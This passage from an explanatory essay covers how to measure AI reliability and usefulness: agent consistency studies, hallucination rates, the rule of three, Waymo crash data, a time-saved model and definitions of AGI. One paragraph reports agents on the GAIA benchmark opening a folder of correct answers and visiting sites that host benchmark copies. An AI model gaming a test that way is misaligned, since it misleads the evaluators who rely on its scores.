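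Mitchell and Martha Lewis did something similar to GPT models that had done well on letter puzzles, such as working out how "pqrs" should change if "abc" changes to "abd". When they shuffled the alphabet or replaced letters with symbols, people did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes an even smaller change, made by researchers at Apple. They added an irrelevant detail to school arithmetic problems, such as five of the kiwis somebody picked being rather small, and the models' scores fell. Those models are now old, but the same method can be used to test any system.

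Agent benchmarks have been slow to adopt repeated testing. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that several of the best-known ones report single runs under ideal conditions. The most thorough attempt so far is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton. It takes four questions from aviation, nuclear power and car safety: whether a system behaves the same way each time, whether it keeps working when conditions change, whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are.

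They tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general office and research tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. (The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.) Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores, on which 1 is perfect:

| What the researchers did | What they scored | Range over 15 agents |
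|---|---|---|
| Ran each task five times | Whether the outcome stayed the same | 0.55–0.87 |
| Reworded the instructions in five ways | Share of original accuracy kept | 0.76–0.96 |
| Made tools fail, with a probability of 20% | Share of original accuracy kept | 0.81–1.00 |
| Changed data formats and field names | Share of original accuracy kept | 0.82–1.00 |
| Asked the agent how confident it was | Whether successes got higher confidence than failures | 0.54–0.75 |

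Most of the agents coped well when a tool broke. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, and the worst-affected agent lost about a quarter of its accuracy. This weakness is awkward because a company can repair its own tools but can't control how customers phrase their requests.

The score in the first row needs careful reading. For each task the researchers take the share of successful runs, p, and calculate (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, since the agent has behaved the same way every time. Princeton lists Claude 3 Haiku, an old and weak model, with a consistency of 0.76 on the airline tasks, although it got only 20.5 per cent of them right. Consistency is therefore worth little to a buyer without the accuracy figure beside it. (An early draft of the study used a faulty formula that gave zero to any task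 with mixed results, so the lower figures still in circulation are out of date.)

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy have brought only small improvements in reliability. On their dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Calling the improvements small is debatable, because the reliability score cannot go above 1 and even the weakest agents score highly for coping with broken tools, which left little room for improvement. The least reliable agent falls 0.31 short of a perfect score and the most reliable 0.13, which is a considerable difference. The finding is better supported for outcome consistency alone. On the airline tasks, accuracy rose from 60.3 per cent with GPT-5.2 to 79.5 per cent with GPT-5.5, while consistency rose from 0.80 to 0.83.

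The researchers also had to fix their own test. An audit found that agents working on GAIA could open a folder containing the correct answers, and that many had gone straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. An agent that looks up the answers will succeed every time on the benchmark, but this method won't work on a user's task that has no answer key.

### Whether the system signals its own failures

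An unreliable system can still be useful if it signals which results need checking. Rabanser and colleagues measure this in two ways that are easy to confuse. Calibration compares stated confidence with results, so a well-calibrated agent is right on 80 per cent of the tasks where it reports 80 per cent confidence. Discrimination measures how well the agent's confidence separates successes from failures. The researchers pair every success with every failure and calculate the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success, so confidence assigned at random would score about 0.5.

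An agent that gets 80 per cent of invoices right and reports 80 per cent confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a bookkeeper decide which invoices to check. That takes discrimination, which means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, but their discrimination has improved on the airline tasks and not on GAIA. The most accurate of the 15 agents, at 80.0 per cent, scored only 0.54 for discrimination, so its users would do almost as well picking results to check at random.

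A simpler signal is whether a model declines to answer instead of guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests this by letting models decline any of its 6,000 factual questions, which cover 42 topics. Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm that runs the test, publishes each model's accuracy and what it calls the hallucination rate. To get this rate, it takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining.

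The leading models guessed at very different rates in autumn 2026. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort.

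Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. One has a hallucination rate of 59 per cent, so it gives 236 wrong answers and declines 164 questions, which means more than a quarter of its answers are wrong. The other has a rate of 4 per cent, so it gives 16 wrong answers and declines 384, and fewer than 3 per cent of its answers are wrong. A user could rely on the second model's answers much more safely, even though both models have the same accuracy.

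A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself, because a model that declined every question would score zero. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably knows few of the answers, had the lowest rate, at 1 per cent. The most accurate model in that ranking, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67 per cent of the questions correctly.

### How bad the failures are

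Two agents can fail equally often but do very different amounts of damage if one puts a date in the wrong format and the other refunds the wrong customer. Rabanser and colleagues had an AI model read the record of each airline task, look for broken rules and grade the severity of each breach as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, with 1 the most severe. To calculate the safety score, they multiplied the share of tasks with a breach by the average severity of those breaches, then subtracted the result from 1.

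GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4 per cent of the airline tasks, or about one in sixteen, with an average severity of 0.6. Its safety score is still high, at 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.96. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breaches across all the models. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a disaster the other 1 per cent would still have a good average. A firm should also keep safety out of its average, and list separately the failures it could not tolerate even once.

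### How many trials a low failure rate needs

Suppose the invoice system processes 30 test invoices without a mistake. Its failure rate may be zero, but a system that fails on 5 per cent of invoices would do the same about one time in five.

When a series of trials produces no failures, statisticians ask how high the failure rate could be before that result became surprising. If the true rate is q, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)^n. Setting that equal to 5 per cent and solving for q gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a failure, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three".

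For the firm's 30 invoices the limit is 10 per cent, and 300 invoices processed without error would lower it to 1 per cent. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. The trials must also resemble the work the system will do. Three hundred copies of one supplier's invoice provide little more evidence than a single trial if all the errors come from other suppliers' invoices. Even a perfect score on the 26 airline tasks would be consistent with failure on up to about 11 per cent of similar tasks, and running each task five times wouldn't help much, because there would still be only 26 different tasks.

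Many more trials are needed for work in which mistakes are serious. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the Princeton study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider the objection that reliability will stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They reply that an agent working alone in a high-stakes job would need to be 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accurate, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course for that. By the rule of three, a buyer would need 3,000 trials without a failure to support the lower figure and 300,000 to support the higher one. A straight-line projection of their reliability scores reaches 100 per cent in three years, they concede, but they don't believe it because they expect going from 99 to 99.9 per cent to be about as hard as going from 90 to 99.

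### Driverless cars, from one good run to 271 million miles

In 2005 a Stanford University car called Stanley drove itself around a 132-mile desert course and won a race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency. This was real progress, because no entrant had got further than about seven miles the year before. But the rule of three applies to miles as well as trials, so 132 miles without a failure is consistent with an average of one failure every 44 miles. The course also had no ordinary traffic. In 2015 the Google project that became Waymo took Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, through Austin with nobody else in the car. The trip showed that a driverless ride on public streets was possible, but not how often one would go wrong.

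Human drivers are a demanding baseline because they rarely have serious crashes. Waymo estimates that in the areas where it operates, human drivers have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless car would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it was no worse. No demonstration is that long, so a company can accumulate the miles only by running a service.

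Waymo has now published an analysis of 271.3 million miles, driven up to June 2026 with nobody at the wheel. Its cars were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on comparable roads. That is 82 per cent fewer, or roughly 180 crashes where people would have had more than 1,000. Serious crashes were 95 per cent fewer. In three cities the company recorded no serious crash at all, so the rule of three applies directly:

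| City | Driverless miles | Upper limit on serious crashes per million miles | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in this respect. Austin is borderline because a slightly stricter version of the rule, which uses 3.7 instead of 3, puts the upper limit on Waymo's rate just above the human rate. Atlanta's record is equally clean, but 8.6 million miles is too few to tell whether the cars are safer there.

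Waymo did this analysis itself and had to make judgement calls. For example, it raised the human injury figures because people don't report every crash to the police. An outside study, by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also found that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, with 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Lewinsky's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans* says the study covered 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, and that Austin was the exception. Waymo didn't open to the public there until 2025, so the Austin sample was probably small. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* adds that companies don't have to report how many miles they drive. Waymo volunteers the figure but others don't, so outsiders can't work out their crash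 rates.

On city streets, a series of demonstrations has become a technology, because strangers order more than half a million rides a week to places they choose. But on 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the operation "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes repeated cases of cars driving into construction zones, and a widely shared video in which one tried to pass a police traffic break. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in the rest of the country too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo continued to offer rides on city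 streets.

This problem didn't show up in the crash figures. Their human baseline leaves out freeways, and a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anybody doesn't add to an injury count. Waymo says nobody was hurt in the November incidents. But the company already knew about the weakness. It had paused freeway routes earlier, in May, also because of construction zones, while it updated its software, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars that might enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

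These failures resemble system A's because they occur under a condition that people can name, and the company can avoid them by keeping its cars off freeways. Before allowing the cars back, the company needs evidence about how they handle construction zones. When it applies the rule of three, it should count only the construction zones the updated cars have passed correctly, not millions of miles on open road.

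## Defining usefulness before measuring it

A system can succeed every time and still not be worth having. If the invoice system matched every invoice correctly, but the bookkeeper had to spend half an hour preparing each one, the firm would do better with the bookkeeper alone. Usefulness here means the net benefit to a stated user, on stated work, compared with the best available alternative. To measure it, the firm has to settle who counts as the user, which work the system is for, what alternative it is compared with, how good the output must be, how much supervision it needs, what it costs, and what period the measurement covers.

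### Seven choices that can reverse a verdict

Suppose an airline's chatbot halves the number of complaints that reach the staff. If it resolves the other half, the airline and its passengers both gain. If those passengers give up instead, the airline saves the same money, so the chatbot is useful to the airline but leaves passengers worse off. The airline's staffing figures would look the same in both cases.

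Usefulness depends on the task, even for the same user. In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* (2024), the technology writer Molly White described using AI coding tools that were good at short functions and repetitive code. But on another project, a Chrome extension, a coding assistant kept suggesting plausible code that didn't work, and White eventually turned it off.

White also used chatbots for proofreading, and they caught real mistakes, which is useful compared with no proofreading. But White pointed out that older proofreading tools work quite well and don't invent errors, so the chatbot's advantage over the best alternative may be small or negative. The best alternative may also include AI. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which compares the economic value of AI systems' work with the energy they use, has two human baselines: an expert working alone and an expert working with AI. A system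 may do better than the expert alone but worse than the expert with AI.

How good an output needs to be depends on what it is for. A rough machine translation is good enough to find out what a supplier's letter is about, but not to decide whether to sign a contract. The need for supervision can also cancel the benefit. A car that steers itself for hours saves its owner no time if the owner has to watch the road, whereas a passenger in a driverless taxi can sleep.

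The last two choices concern price and the period measured. A system that saves a firm $400 a month is a good buy at $100 a month and a bad one at $500. A programmer who uses AI to finish a feature in a day instead of a week looks very productive that week, but if colleagues spend two weeks fixing the code the following spring, a measurement that covers the whole year will show a loss. Conversely, a system that takes a month to install will look bad in the first month even if it pays for itself by the summer.

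There is no correct set of answers, but the firm should write down its own before the trial, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose the ones that favour whatever it has already bought.

### The expected time of a job done with AI

A simple model brings several of these choices together. A person can do a job by hand in T minutes. With AI, the person gets a draft and spends c minutes checking it, which can end in three ways:

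- The draft is good, and the job is finished.
- The person catches a failure, which happens with probability d, and does the job by hand in another T minutes.
- The person misses an error, which happens with probability m, and somebody later loses L minutes putting it right.

Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the checking time gives

expected time with AI = c + dT + mL

Suppose a job takes 60 minutes by hand, checking the AI's draft takes 10 minutes, and 30 per cent of drafts fail. If the checker catches every failure, d is 0.3 and m is 0. The expected time is 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 28 minutes, so the AI saves 32 minutes on average.

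Now suppose the checker misses one failure in six, so d is 0.25 and m is 0.05, and each missed error adds 600 minutes. The expected time rises to 10 + 15 + 30 = 55 minutes, and the AI saves only 5. The AI still fails on 30 per cent of jobs, as before, but missed errors on one job in twenty remove most of the benefit.

The AI saves time as long as c + dT + mL is less than T, which we can rearrange as

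c + mL < (1 − d)T

The right-hand side is the time the AI saves on manual work, and the left-hand side is the time that the person and everyone downstream spend as a result of using it. In the second example these are 45 and 40 minutes. Solving for L gives a break-even point of (45 − 10) / 0.05 = 700 minutes lost per missed error. This is useful because few firms know exactly how much time a missed error takes up, but many could say whether it is more than 700 minutes. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recommends publishing such a break-even figure with every claim about time saved. For example, a tool that saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if each error takes up less than 600 minutes (18 / 0.03).

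The last step is to subtract the price of the system. If the person's time costs $30 an hour, or 50 cents a minute, the first example saves $16 a job and the second saves $2.50. A system that costs $3 a job therefore leaves a gain of $13 a job in the first example but a loss of 50 cents in the second. One-off costs are divided by the number of jobs, so $6,000 of installation work adds $6 a job over a thousand jobs but only 60 cents a job over ten thousand.

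Checking time limits the speedup even from a perfect AI. If every draft were correct but a person still spent 10 minutes checking each one, a 60-minute job could go at most six times faster. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, uses nearly the same formula, but adds the model's running time and has no term for missed errors. When an expert reviewed every output and redid the failures, GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster, although OpenAI had announced that leading models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo calculates that review time alone would have capped GPT-5's speedup at 3.6 times.

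A person who catches a failure could also ask the AI to try again. If each attempt has an independent 70 per cent chance of success, the person needs about 1.4 attempts (1/0.7) on average, and so spends about 14 minutes checking instead of 28 minutes checking and redoing. This saving depends on the system failing at random, as System B did.

The model omits the time spent writing instructions and waiting for the draft, and it assumes the person redoes the whole job even when a five-minute correction might do. An average L does not distinguish many small nuisances from a rare disaster. More importantly, the model assumes that people working by hand never make mistakes. If they leave a 600-minute error in 2 per cent of jobs, the expected time by hand is 60 + 0.02 × 600 = 72 minutes. The second example then takes 10 + 0.25 × 72 + 30 = 58 minutes with AI, and the saving rises from 5 minutes to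 14.

The model also doesn't cover work that nobody would otherwise have done. White mentions the programmer Simon Willison, who found that language models made him more ambitious and more likely to start side projects. Those projects may well be worthwhile, but it would be wrong to count the weeks they would have taken by hand as time saved.

### How much checking is worth doing

The formula treats checking time and the chance of missing an error as separate numbers, although the first largely determines the second. Lijo asks us to imagine two analysts who get the same AI draft of a one-page brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in 6 minutes. The second analyst does better if we measure only time, but saved the extra 28 minutes by leaving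 both wrong figures for someone else to find.

Lijo models this using search theory. If a draft contains an error, and the checker has the same chance of finding it in each minute of looking, the chance of still missing it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time to find one. The table applies this to the 60-minute job, with failures in 30 per cent of drafts, a κ of 5 minutes and 600 minutes lost for each missed error.

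| Minutes of checking | Jobs with a missed error | Minutes the worker saves | Minutes saved after paying for missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60 | −120 |
| 5 | 11% | 44 | −23 |
| 10 | 4.1% | 34 | 10 |
| 15 | 1.5% | 28 | 19 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 22 | 19 |
| 30 | under 0.1% | 12 | 12 |

A firm that timed only the worker would conclude that less checking is always better. If it also counted missed errors, it would tell the worker to check for about 17 minutes.

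Checking stops being worthwhile when another minute of it would save less than a minute on average. Each minute gives the checker a one-in-five chance of finding any error that is still there. Finding it saves 540 minutes, because redoing the job takes 60 minutes and missing the error wastes 600. The expected saving therefore falls below a minute when the chance of a remaining error is less than 5/540, or about 0.9 per cent.

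That threshold does not depend on how often the AI fails. If a new version failed on 10 per cent of drafts instead of 30, a sensible worker would cut the checking from about 17 minutes to 12 and still leave an error in about 0.9 per cent of jobs, so the work would be faster but no more accurate. Accuracy would improve only once the AI's own failure rate fell below 0.9 per cent, when checking would no longer be worthwhile. By the rule of three, the firm would need more than 300 faultless drafts to establish that. Lijo finds that these exact results fail under some other patterns of search. Under all of the patterns, though, a worker who thinks the AI is better than it is will finish no later and miss at least as many errors.

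Lijo tested that conclusion on an AI reviewer, which checked briefs written by another AI against recent company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It then let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, up from none. The experiment involved no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how far people would cut their checking. But many people seem to check very little. Lockey and Gillespie's survey, reported in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (2025), found that 66 per cent of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it.

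### OpenAI's "economically valuable work"

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines the company's goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like Nilsson's employment test, this definition avoids arguments about what thinking is, and it sounds like something an economist could measure. But Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, objects that it does not set boundaries for occupations, quality, supervision, cost or time.

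Each of those gaps could change the answer. "Most" work could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages. A system that did every well-paid office job but couldn't lift a box might meet the definition if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by hours. Paid childcare counts as economically valuable, but looking after one's own children apparently doesn't. Fletcher and Khan (2026) ask in *Pathways to AGI* whether a system must outperform the best humans at each task, average humans or humans picked at random. "Highly autonomous" doesn't specify whether one manager may supervise a hundred AI workers, and "outperform" would allow a system that does better work at ten times the price.

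The most awkward question is which year's work to count. If AI did half of today's work, many people would probably move to other jobs, and "most economically valuable work" would then refer to different work. Some forecasters avoid this by fixing the list of jobs in advance. Aguilera Briones mentions a threshold that a system meets if it could fill more than 90 per cent of the economic roles that existed in 2025, whether or not employers use it.

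A mission statement can be somewhat vague, but the Charter also makes a promise that depends on the meaning of AGI. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI leaves the details to individual agreements, and without a settled meaning of success, two companies could disagree about whether the same system triggered the promise.

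More precise versions have other faults. According to leaked documents that Fletcher and Khan cite, Microsoft and OpenAI tied the declaration of AGI to $100 billion in profits. Profits are measurable, but they depend on prices, competitors and the cost of computers as well as on what the system can do. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers an "Economic Turing Test", which an AI agent passes if an employer tries it in a job and then hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann's threshold is half of all jobs, weighted by money. The threshold defines "most" and the employer judges the quality, but the agent must again pass for a person, as in the imitation game.

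OpenAI has not kept to one definition of AGI. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes systems that are "generally smarter than humans" and does not mention work. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeats the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but doesn't define the term.

The best defence of the economic definition, given by Aguilera Briones, is that it ties an abstract debate to a consequence people care about. The corresponding criticism is that economic value isn't a property of a mind, since a machine may replace a worker just because it is cheap. That criticism is sound if we want to measure intelligence, but it doesn't undermine the Charter's wording as a measure of usefulness, because low cost is a legitimate advantage in a useful machine. The missing boundaries are a more serious problem for that wording.

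### Entertainment and companionship

A film studio does economically valuable work, but the time model can't measure that value, because audiences want to spend time watching films. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) describes a one-minute AI-generated video in which a cat leaves her poor ginger partner for a rich white cat with a luxury car. The white cat has a badly drawn third leg, and the ginger one has human fingers. The video has 186.5 million views. If every view lasted the full minute, people have spent about 355 years watching it.

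Critics call such videos "slop". *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers et al., 2026) lists three typical features: superficial competence, far less effort than the same thing would take without AI, and mass production for a mass audience. These features mostly describe how a video is made, and a viewer can still enjoy it. For that viewer, the video was useful in the sense meant here, despite the third leg. But view counts are weak evidence of enjoyment, because an app often chooses what to play next, and someone who watches for a minute and regrets it adds as much to the count as someone who loved the video. It would be better to ask viewers whether they would choose the video again over whatever else they might have watched.

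Companionship is a harder case because being convincing is part of the service, even for users who, like Weizenbaum's secretary, know they are typing to a program. Its usefulness also depends heavily on what the user would have done otherwise and how long a period we consider. A chatbot may comfort someone who would otherwise have talked to nobody, but be a poor substitute for phoning a sister. It may cheer a person up tonight and leave them with fewer friends in a year. A company that measures success by hours of conversation would count all these outcomes as equally good.

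### Savings that somebody else pays for

An office worker can save time with AI by leaving a colleague to check its output. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show mathematically how this can be a rational choice for the worker and a bad one for the employer. In their example, a worker succeeds at 75 per cent of tasks without AI, while the AI succeeds at 65 per cent. The worker gains 8 points from each success and loses 6 from each failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12.

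Suppose that doing the task by hand takes the worker 3 points of effort, that the employer bears 30 per cent of that burden, and that this worker is too bad at spotting the AI's errors for checking to be worthwhile. By hand, the worker expects 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 3 = 1.5 points. Passing on the AI's output unchecked brings 3.1, so the worker does that. The employer's expected benefit falls from 6.6 points to 4.9. Doing what the employer wants would leave the worker worse off, so the choice doesn't reflect laziness or a mistaken view of the AI.

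In September 2025 researchers from Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp gave the name "workslop" to AI-generated work that "appears polished but lacks real substance" (*Harvard Business Review*, quoted in Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, 2025). Examples include a long report that never reaches a conclusion, or slides that the recipient has to redo. In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"*, 40 per cent of American desk workers said they had received some in the previous month. These workers estimated that each instance took them 1 hour and 51 minutes to deal with. BetterUp put the cost at $186 per employee per month, or more than $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people.

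Those two amounts aren't quite consistent. For all 10,000 employees, $186 a month would come to about $22 million a year, so the $9 million is right only if roughly 40 per cent of them bear the cost. BetterUp also sells coaching as a remedy. The academic version of the study, *Workslop*, is based on 962 desk workers and has similar results. Thirty-eight per cent had received workslop and lost about 3.4 hours a month to it, and 52.7 per cent admitted to sending some.

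The economist Jason Collins found the cost estimates unconvincing. In *Is there an AI workslop problem?* (2025), he points out that people produced plenty of bad work before AI, and that the same senders might have produced bad work without it. The survey also asked about unhelpful AI work but not about helpful AI work or time saved, so it can't show whether AI made anyone less productive overall.

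BetterUp has one comparison relevant to Collins's first point. Alex Liebscher, one of its researchers, told the journalist Katie Jacobs that each instance took recipients about 20 minutes longer than if the sender hadn't used AI. The recipients were guessing, but if they were right, they would have spent most of the 1 hour and 51 minutes on the sender's work even without AI. The monthly cost would fall proportionately, from $186 to about $34. Even the extra 20 minutes is a loss to the organisation only if the sender saved less time than that. If the sender saved an hour, the organisation gained 40 minutes, although the recipient lost 20 and had good reason to be annoyed.

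So the survey is decent evidence that many people receive AI-generated work that annoys them, but poor evidence of what that work costs. Other research supports the complaint. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, asked Microsoft employees what they thought of colleagues who send them AI-assisted work. The most common demand, made by 630 people (63.6 per cent), was that the sender read and verify it first. If the sender hadn't read the work, one respondent asked, "why should I?" Several objected to colleagues who add a note asking the recipient to check everything.

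In *AI Workslop*, de Fine Licht (2026) argues that a bad document does not prove that its sender made no effort. Managers control workloads, deadlines and AI policies, while workers control how carefully they check. On this view, it is wrong for senders to pass on a substantial burden they could reasonably have avoided, but passing on a burden may be permissible if the harm is minor or working conditions make it unavoidable. One of the Microsoft employees admitted to dumping work into an AI tool because the company tells people to.

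Some of the losses fall on people outside the firm. Lockey and Gillespie recount that Deloitte Australia apologised to the federal government in October 2025 after a report that cost A$440,000 turned out to contain AI-generated errors. In other cases, each person loses so little that nobody complains. A seller might save 5 hours by using AI to write a thousand nearly identical product listings. If 10,000 shoppers each spend 10 seconds scrolling past them, they lose nearly 28 hours between them. The tool is useful to the seller, but the net loss is about 23 hours.

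### Useful and good overall

Whether a tool is good for the world is a larger question than whether it is useful, because it depends on the tool's effects on everyone. Andy Masley, a blogger, complains that when he calls chatbots useful, people assume he means that they are good for the world. He gives the counterexample of nuclear weapons, which he would prefer did not exist but which are extremely useful to the countries that have them. He says much the same about guns, alcohol and TikTok. A critic could therefore agree that chatbots are good at sorting a list and still believe that the world would be better without them because they spread so much false information and tempt people to skip so much necessary thinking.

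Masley reasonably thinks that the broader question is open but the narrower one is settled, and that anyone who still calls chatbots useless for everything is "obviously just wrong". One reader objected that companies encourage the confusion by selling chatbots as a tool for almost anything and promising that AI will change everything. This explains why people confuse the two claims, but they are still different.

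White agrees that AI tools are useful, and warns other critics that denying it weakens their case with readers who have benefited from the tools. She compares the tools to an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern. But she doubts that the benefits justify the electricity and water the tools use, or the harm to badly paid workers who label data and look at disturbing material, writers whose work companies take without consent, and people targeted with deepfakes and harassment. Most of this burden falls on people who will never save time by using the tools.

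White's estimate of the benefits is out of date. She wrote that a coding assistant was "not going to architect a project for you", but AI agents now often complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. That strengthens the case for usefulness, but it doesn't settle whether the benefits outweigh the harms, because more capable tools can also do more harm and many more people use them. There is also no agreed way to weigh a harassment victim's distress against the time someone else saves on office work.

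White has another objection that applies even to a buyer who cares only about the firm's own time. She asks of the tasks that AI does well enough, such as routine reports and padded emails, "do we even want to be doing these things?" If nobody reads a monthly report, the best alternative to writing it with AI is not to write it. In the time model's first example, the AI would still count as saving 32 minutes a month, even though the firm had spent 28 minutes on a report that nobody wanted.

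## Testing systems on samples of paid work

Exams are an easy way to test an AI system but a weak guide to whether it can do a job. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of people who sit the American bar exam. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* that this "tells us remarkably little" about AI's ability to practise law. They argue that the exam gives too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to practical skills, which are much harder to test on a computer. Language models are very good at recalling and applying what they have memorised, so exams test them on what they do best.

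Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in methods from progress in applications. A better way of training language models is a method. Software that a law firm trusts to draft its contracts is an application, and it may come years later or not at all. They think benchmarks are useful for measuring methods, but that people often mistake the results for progress in applications, and that this has caused much of the hype about sudden economic change.

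Legal benchmarks now give some direct evidence for their view. Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, has a benchmark of 1,749 tasks that require a model to produce finished documents, such as memos and marked-up contracts. The best score in *APEX Benchmarks*, from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write and grade tasks for AI developers, was 27.4 per cent in late November 2026, by Google's Gemini 4 Argon. One missing item fails the whole document, so a lawyer might still use some of the failures as first drafts. Even so, the best-scoring model, which is far stronger than GPT-4, failed nearly three-quarters of the tasks.

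### Three benchmarks built from paid work

Several research groups have tried to close this gap by testing AI systems on work that people pay for. OpenAI's *GDPval* covers 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses 240 freelance projects. Mercor's *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

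| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Usual output | Office documents | Designs, video, audio, 3D models | Short written answers |
| Grader | Experts in the occupation | Trained human evaluators | AI model with a checklist |
| A success | At least as good as an expert's work | At least as good as a freelancer's, and acceptable to a client | Every item on the checklist correct |

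OpenAI's researchers used national statistics to pick the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP and, within each, the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. In one task, which Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* prints in full, a touring band's sound technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for the next venue, showing where every amplifier, microphone and monitor goes, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The bass player also plays the accordion, which needs its own connection.

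The RLI researchers paid freelancers an average of $41 for an old project, including its brief and files, and kept 240 of the 550 projects they collected. The work had originally cost $633 on average, with a median of $200. In one project, a designer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features.

Of the three, RLI comes closest to being a sample of a market, because most of its projects come from real transactions, but the sample isn't random. RLI excludes projects that need physical work, conversation with the client or a long wait for results, and the final set covers 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, the freelance website. It also excludes work that graders couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. AI systems are strong at programming, so this exclusion has probably lowered their scores.

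Mercor's tasks come from staged projects. Teams of professionals spent five to ten days playing the partners, associates and analysts on an imaginary job, such as an expansion plan for a wellness company, while one of them played the customer. Each project's emails, spreadsheets and drafts became a "world" of 166 files on average, and professionals then wrote tasks about it. The task writers could test a task on leading models and rewrite it, so the tasks are probably harder for AI than typical work in the same jobs.

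A system taking GDPval or RLI gets a complete brief and little more than the files it needs. On APEX-Agents it gets a short request and a whole world, most of which is irrelevant. For example, it might have to report a company's price-to-earnings ratio, taking the price from a financial model and the earnings from the accounts of a particular date. The division is trivial, and most of the work is finding the right two numbers. Mercor also turns off web search so that every run has the same information, while systems taking the other two benchmarks may browse the web.

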